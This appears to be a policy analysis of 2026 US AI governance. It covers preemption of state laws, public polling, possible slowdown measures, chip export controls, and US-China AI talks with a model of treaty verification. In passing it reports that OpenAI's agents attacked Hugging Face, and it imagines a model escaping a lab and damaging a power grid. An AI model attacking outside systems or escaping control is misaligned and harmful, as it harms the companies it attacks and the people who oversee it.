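The states can act while Congress and the president disagree, and the administration has been trying to stop them for a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December that cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In its March legislative framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

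None of these is an act of Congress. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any court had ruled on it, the governor signed a replacement that Butler's group says drops many important safety and testing requirements. Other pressures may have contributed, but a state can back down without knowing whether it legally has to.

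The administration also helped defeat a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

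Fiefia's bill wouldn't have made any lab slow down. In September the White House asked companies to voluntarily accept controls and auditors, which are at least as intrusive as publishing a safety plan. So the White House probably objected to the Utah bill less because it would burden labs than because a state would impose the burden by law.

Many Republicans outside Washington disagree with the White House. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary four months after the letter, though one local race is weak evidence about AI. He was also one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has attacked the White House for possibly blocking such laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI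 laws*.

Existing state laws do more to make AI labs transparent than to slow them down. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October. Neither law limits how fast labs can develop AI. But Amodei says his principles are meant for states too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. If California required a waiting period, it could slow most frontier AI development in America without a vote in Congress. The Justice Department would very likely sue, and labs might move some of their work elsewhere.

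### What do Americans want?

Two national polls in September found that most Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

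CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and people tended to say it should slow down instead. But most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. People who hold both views want roughly what Amodei wants, a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead.

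The AP-NORC poll suggests how people might choose if they couldn't have both. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans gave more weight to competition with China than Democrats did, but the parties differed little on human control.

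These answers don't show whether mentioning China changes people's minds about slowing down. To find out, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about a slowdown and ask the other half the same question after saying that Chinese labs might carry on. Neither poll reports such a comparison. Also, someone who considers competition with China less important might still oppose a slowdown after hearing that it would use up four months of the country's seven-month lead.

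The timing of the polls may have raised the numbers. CBS began interviewing four days after Amodei's essay, and AP-NORC was conducting its poll when OpenAI's second pause became news. Public concern could fade, or grow after another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Politicians have little to gain from simply claiming to be trustworthy on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue, but only 23% trusted Democrats more than Republicans on it. The largest share, 39%, trusted neither party to do a good job.

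### Which measures would be easiest to accept?

The table ranks seven measures from most to least acceptable in Washington over the next two years. The order is a judgement based on what officials have done and said.

| Measure | Best evidence of support | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security rules | The June order; the accord's internal controls | Companies resent orders without reasons |
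| 2. Testing before release | Agencies tested Fable 5; the accord asks for auditors; the FRONTIER Act began with sponsors from both parties | The White House resists state mandates |
| 3. Release delays | The June order had the same effect as one; labs delay models without objection | A fixed legal delay would cost American companies sales |
| 4. Waiting periods before AI research use | Trahan's draft would make labs disclose and audit this research | A wait slows research itself |
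| 5. Capability thresholds | Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI want limits on capability | An agency would need power to stop training |
| 6. Caps on computing power | Amodei suggested one in September | Amodei now prefers thresholds; the White House wants more data centres |
| 7. A full pause | Sanders's call to hit the brakes | Trump, Amodei and most of the public oppose stopping |

Washington is more likely to accept measures that apply to finished AI models than measures that apply to the research behind them. Officials can test a model or keep it from foreigners without conceding that America should develop AI more slowly, but requiring a waiting period would concede that. Acceptance also depends on who decides. The White House welcomed auditors when companies agreed to them, but opposed a milder Utah bill that would have imposed legal requirements.

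The middle of the ranking is the least certain. Waiting periods rank above capability thresholds because a wait is short, has a fixed end and doesn't require officials to judge how dangerous a model is. But thresholds might appeal more to people worried about China, since a lab whose safety work kept up would lose no time. Officials could also present thresholds as a security measure, for example by basing one on a model's ability to break into well-defended computer systems. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, already wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

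Caps on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to fight them. The company has influence. Lau and colleagues report that when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, Trump lobbied the board himself, and Huang was back within 11 days.

A serious accident could quickly change Washington's priorities. In June the government acted within three days of one model's release because of a reported flaw in its safeguards. If a model escaped from a lab and damaged a power grid, the same officials might stop training runs that they now refuse to slow.

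Some of the measures most acceptable to Washington would do little about a model that causes harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Security rules are more useful against this kind of harm. A rule that labs must isolate tests of hacking ability from the internet might have stopped the attack. It would also make American models harder to steal, so a White House that cares mainly about beating China has good reason to accept it.

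### The best case for the White House

Officials could make a better case for their position than Trump does in his posts. They could argue that if Washington slows its labs and the American lead turns out to be closer to four months than nine, it can't recover the lost time. But it can still intervene, as it did in June, if it lets the labs continue and the dangers turn out to be worse than expected. On this view, the government should keep its ability to act in an emergency and not commit in advance to a slower pace.

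They could also point to what labs have done without a law. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of finding a problem and restarted when it judged the problem fixed. A legally required 60-day wait would apply even if a model passed every test on the first day.

There is a good argument against the regulator too. An agency that could stop any frontier training run would have enormous power over a handful of companies, and the June order shows how an administration might use it. Officials took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and never explained why. A Democrat who believes the order was a punishment should hesitate to give the same administration authority over training, and a Republican might have the same worry about the next president.

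A single national rulebook would also be easier to follow than fifty. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is a poor basis for policy, but the cost of complying with many different laws is real, especially for a small developer.

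Waiting until an emergency to intervene works only if the government notices the danger in time. If AI research speeds up sharply inside a lab, officials may learn of it only after the lab has built something it can't control. To keep the option to intervene, the government needs inspectors and incident reports, which the White House has so far left to the companies' goodwill. A catastrophe can't be undone either, so irreversible loss is a reason for caution about racing as well as about slowing down.

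The labs' voluntary pauses are also less reassuring than they sound, because no lab has yet had to choose between a long delay and keeping its place among its rivals.

The White House's case is much stronger against a long slowdown that only American labs observe, or an agency that can act without giving reasons, than against a short wait with published rules. A short wait would use up little of the American lead over China as long as each new model speeds up research only modestly.

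## Could a wider lead or a deal with Beijing make room for more safety?

American labs could spend more time on safety if they were further ahead of China, or if Chinese labs slowed down as well. With a seven-month lead, American labs working at half speed would lose their advantage after 14 months. Doubling the lead would give them 28 months. A deal in which Chinese labs slowed to three-quarters speed would also give them 28 months, because China would then catch up half as fast. If both countries slowed down equally, the lead would never run out.

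The Trump administration is pursuing a version of both a wider lead and a deal with Beijing. In one week of November 2026, it tightened its chip controls and discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. But it didn't design either policy to give labs more time for safety, and each can hinder the other.

### How chip controls are meant to buy time

A lab with fewer chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, stresses the experiments because labs need them to discover better training methods. On this view, a lab that is short of chips eventually falls behind on methods too. The Institute for Progress estimates that halving China's computing power would add a little over three months to the lead that American labs should have from chips alone.

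The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China and restricts the equipment China needs to make its own. Chinese chipmakers can't get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and they can't yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that this was still the best chip they could buy, but that they had ordered very few because China was trying to build its own. So the H200 policy has done little to shrink the American lead so far, but only because China has chosen not to buy. If Chinese labs bought enough H200s to double their computing power, the expected lead would shrink by about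 three months.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips without a licence. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. American rules clearly covered shipping a chip to China, but it was less clear whether they stopped a Chinese company from using the same chip in Malaysia over the internet.

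In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Colossus One, the data centre Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has almost 300 times as many chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

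If the rule deprived Chinese companies of all their rented and smuggled chips, at the end of 2027 they would have about 60% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, that would add about two and a half months to the American lead. If Chinese labs made up half of this through distillation, a little over one month would remain, slightly less than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model. The leading Chinese labs may rent a larger share of their chips than China as a whole does, in which case the rule would hurt them more.

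Washington is unlikely to get the full benefit of such a rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that it would require monitoring data centres across several countries, and that any restriction would be "a matter of degrees and effort". The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. ByteDance runs one of the largest and also trains frontier models, so inspectors would have to check what it was using its rented chips for.

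The rule could also fail in court. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was not itself subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department had also backed a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and told Commerce to issue it.

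### The chip bills in Congress

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the new rule a firmer legal basis. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act is meant to help the government find out where exported chips end up. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) listed both kinds of measure among those senators were considering in mid-November.

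The MATCH Act would press allied countries to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's. Their controls matter because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Congress was preparing legislation on both chips and equipment.

Nvidia has beaten such bills before. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 congressional leaders planned to drop limits on the company's foreign sales from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a victory for Nvidia's lobbying. A year later Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said that senators were working hard to pass chip restrictions before the end of 2026. Which party controls Congress may matter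 less for chip restrictions than for AI safety, since Republicans and Democrats both want tighter controls.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. This gives American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the second, the United States does nothing or loosens the controls, and Chinese labs draw close or move ahead. China's government then shapes the rules for AI and uses the best models to automate repression.

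Anthropic believes a wider lead would also help safety. If the two countries were almost level, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate them. The paper also says the prospects for safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage.

An advantage in chips alone probably can't produce a lead at the top of Anthropic's range. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress's conversion puts the expected lead from that advantage at about 11 months, even if Chinese labs gained nothing from distillation. A 12-month lead would require 13 times as much computing power, and a 24-month lead almost 170 times as much.

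Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, is more optimistic. In July he put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. The paper argues that the lead could be longer than chips alone would explain, because AI will increasingly do the research. American labs could then use their extra chips to run more AI researchers, and their advantage would compound. This is possible, but such a lead would depend on the kind of research that Amodei now wants to slow down.

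### Nvidia's case against the controls

Jensen Huang has argued that the controls haven't slowed China and mainly help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could, because Chinese customers wouldn't accept deliberately weakened ones (Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025)). If he is right, the United States is giving up sales and influence without gaining any time.

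The evidence is against his first claim. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage of computing power one of their main limits and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". China has kept the gap to a few months despite the controls, but the gap might be smaller without them.

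His second claim is more plausible. A Chinese company that can't count on buying from Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, and each order helps Huawei improve. Investors seem to expect demand for domestic chips. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% when they began trading in December 2025.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so China is falling further behind even as it invests. Nvidia can now sell China the H200, a good chip, but China has bought few because it wants its own. This is partial evidence that lifting the controls now wouldn't stop Beijing from building a chip industry, although years of controls may have taught Chinese leaders not to depend on American suppliers.

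Both sides could be right, because controls can give American labs more time in 2027 and still help produce a strong Chinese chip industry by 2035. They are therefore more useful for a short slowdown during a dangerous phase of development than for holding China back permanently.

Huang defended Nvidia before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China.

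Huang conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, but blamed "our customer's customer's customer" and said Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. In June 2025, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it wouldn't sell to. Huang also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). The company has since appointed a chief compliance officer and introduced software to detect smuggling.

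The hearing damaged Huang's credibility more than his economic argument. Senator Pete Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you're saying," but controls could help Huawei whether or not Huang told the truth about Megaspeed.

In her opening statement, Warren called for limits on AI development at home and an end to sales that help China's military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also wanted to stop the chip sales but said, "Losing this race is not an option." A bipartisan majority for chip controls therefore wouldn't necessarily support using the extra time for safety.

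### Do labs spend a longer lead on safety?

The best historical test is the period after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 was 14 months ahead of Chinese models, the widest gap Epoch AI has found, and OpenAI was also well ahead of its American rivals for most of that time. If labs use their leads to do more safety work, OpenAI should have done so then.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months on testing, safety research and improvements before releasing it. But in May 2024 it dissolved the safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, released that month, into a single week. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's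 annual developer conference, so competition with Google is a likelier reason for the hurry than competition with China.

In 2026 the lead over China was about half as long, yet OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic postponed a training run. Labs seem to have become more careful because their models were more powerful and had attacked real companies. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, since Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. But it is evidence against the idea that a longer lead is enough to make a lab careful.

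Mythos is a better example of a lead being used for safety. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but let selected partners use it to find flaws in their software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had been about to publish an equally strong open-weight model, the developers would have had much less time to fix them.

The difference may be what the company had decided to do with the time. Anthropic has made a commitment of this kind by promising to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, but the promise lapses if even one American competitor is close. If Congress tightens chip controls to give labs time for safety work, it will probably also have to require every American lab to use some of that time for it.

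### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The other way to gain time is for China to slow down too. The two governments have begun to talk about AI but haven't agreed to slow down. They held their first round of talks under the current arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the round.

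Later that month Xi visited Washington. He and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them an AI dialogue.

The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped and attacked another country's computers. Without a warning, that country's government might think the attack was deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side has said publicly who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, or what a government should do after receiving one. A lab might also be slow to tell its own government that it had lost control of a model, and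 until it did, the government would have nothing to pass on.

Bessent expected the two sides to go further in November and exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary didn't mention either subject. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi had agreed to something similar about nuclear weapons with President Biden in 2024.

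The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government seems to have announced any results. The two countries have made nothing public that limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so the talks haven't yet given anyone more time for safety.

They could do so without a formal speed limit. If the dialogue persuaded Chinese labs to spend a month on safety before training each new model, American labs could spend an extra month too without losing any of their lead. Chinese labs have room to improve, since Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading ones had published any results from safety tests. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a good start, although checks made only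 before release might not slow development at all.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

Chinese leaders talk about AI risk more readily than Trump does. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during his September visit that AI must develop under human control. In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called on both countries to work together on AI development and governance. But Beijing doesn't seem to have officially answered Amodei's call for a slowdown. The hostile reaction in the Communist Party's Global Times shows that Chinese readers could easily see a slowdown as a plan to keep China behind.

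Amodei's essay put agreements with authoritarian states after chip controls and a larger lead, so to Beijing it looks like an offer to negotiate after China has lost.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much the chip dispute has to hold up talks. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that Beijing wants political trust first, and would like Washington to remove "containment measures" such as export controls if Washington wants cooperation on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Events so far fit Sun's view better. Washington issued its rule on rented chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing called it a breach of the two leaders' understandings, but Xi still agreed to the statement on military AI. But China gives up little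 by promising to keep people involved. Limiting its best labs would be a much bigger concession, and Beijing might well demand chips in return.

### Trading chip controls for a slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a deal that limits both countries, and argue that to get one, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China, most obviously by tightening chip restrictions. Washington would give up some of its power to hold China back in exchange for a Chinese promise to slow down.

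This is at odds with Anthropic's plan to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead can give Washington a strong bargaining position, but if China won't sign a deal that keeps it second, the United States would at some point have to let Chinese labs narrow the gap, or at least promise them a way to do so.

The 2013 race model shows why a deal with Beijing would be difficult. If both sides agree to complete safety, the side that is behind gains by cheating whenever the lead is smaller than its enmity, meaning how much it would mind the other side winning. The more a deal lets China catch up, the more China could gain by breaking it, and the more the United States would need inspections.

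We can extend the model to ask how good those inspections would have to be. Call the lead Δ and the laggard's enmity *e*. The laggard gets 1 − *e* if it keeps the deal and almost 1 − Δ if it cheats and wins. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, and both sides then go back to racing, which gives the laggard (Δ / *e*)(1 − *e*). The laggard has no reason to cheat if

(1 − *p*)(1 − Δ) + *p*(Δ / *e*)(1 − *e*) ≤ 1 − *e*.

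When the lead is smaller than the enmity, this simplifies to *p* ≥ *e*. Inspectors then need to catch at least half of all cheating if the enmity is 0.5, and at least nine-tenths if it is 0.9.

Threatening to tighten controls if China cheats makes inspections easier. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, inspectors need to catch only 29% of cheating, instead of 50%, if the tighter controls would leave a caught cheater with nothing. But if the threat makes Beijing more hostile and enmity rises to 0.8, they need to catch 71%. The threat works best if Washington presents the controls as a penalty for breaking the deal and doesn't impose them while China complies, because controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to comply.

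### What would inspectors have to check?

For a mutual slowdown, each country would need some way to check the other's chips, data centres and training runs. The table lists what inspectors could use.

| What to check | What could help now | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers' records; Nvidia's tracking software | Smuggled chips; chips made in China |
| Data centres | Satellite images; power use; ownership checks | What the chips are doing |
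| Training runs | Developers' records of each run | False records; work split between sites |
| AI-run research | Embedded evaluators | Labs that don't let outsiders in |

Large data centres are the easiest to find, because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors could safely ignore small ones when looking for a big training run. Running at full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, a site with 750 H100 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate a developer. A lab that wanted to cheat would have to combine many such sites.

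Chips are harder to track than they should be. Warren told the Senate that Huang had once claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that some were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Some governments are starting to collect better information. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But inspectors will learn less from American sellers' records as China makes more of its own chips. If export controls speed up China's chip industry, they will eventually make a slowdown harder to verify.

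Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough information about the training to show how it had produced them. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the saved weights. No country uses such a system to check another country's labs, and each would worry that inspectors might steal its models.

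Training has also changed since then. Post-training takes a growing share of computing power, and labs can spread much of it across many machines that appear to be serving customers. A ban on using a new model for AI research would be even harder to check, because the same model can write code for customers and for its own successor. Governments could probably verify a limit on very large pretraining runs sooner than they could verify the waiting period Amodei proposes, although the waiting period deals more directly with recursive self-improvement.

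### China's hold on critical minerals

China can also put pressure on the United States. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into products such as missiles and drones. In 2025 Xi used this dominance to make Trump retreat from tariffs of more than 100% and to block an American rule that would have sanctioned many more Chinese companies. Chan points out that American data centres also need many Chinese components. A trade war over chips could therefore slow American labs without giving them any more time for safety.

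This has made Washington cautious. By September the administration had avoided harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. It tightened the rules on rented chips only in November, after the Megaspeed scandal, and Beijing warned of countermeasures.

Beijing has been careful too. On 24 November it extended, only until 27 January 2027, its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Other licensing rules still apply, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

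China could respond to a cut in chip supplies by cutting mineral supplies, which weakens the threat Goldstein and Salib have in mind. Washington could make the threat more credible by finding other mineral suppliers, but mines and refineries take years to build.

The AI dialogue also began inside the trade talks, with Bessent and He in charge of both. Bessent's department wrote the November chip rule too, so he is well placed to offer looser chip controls in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, but he could instead trade them for concessions on soybeans or rare earths. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when the truce will have less than a month left and tariffs will probably seem more urgent than the speed of AI development.
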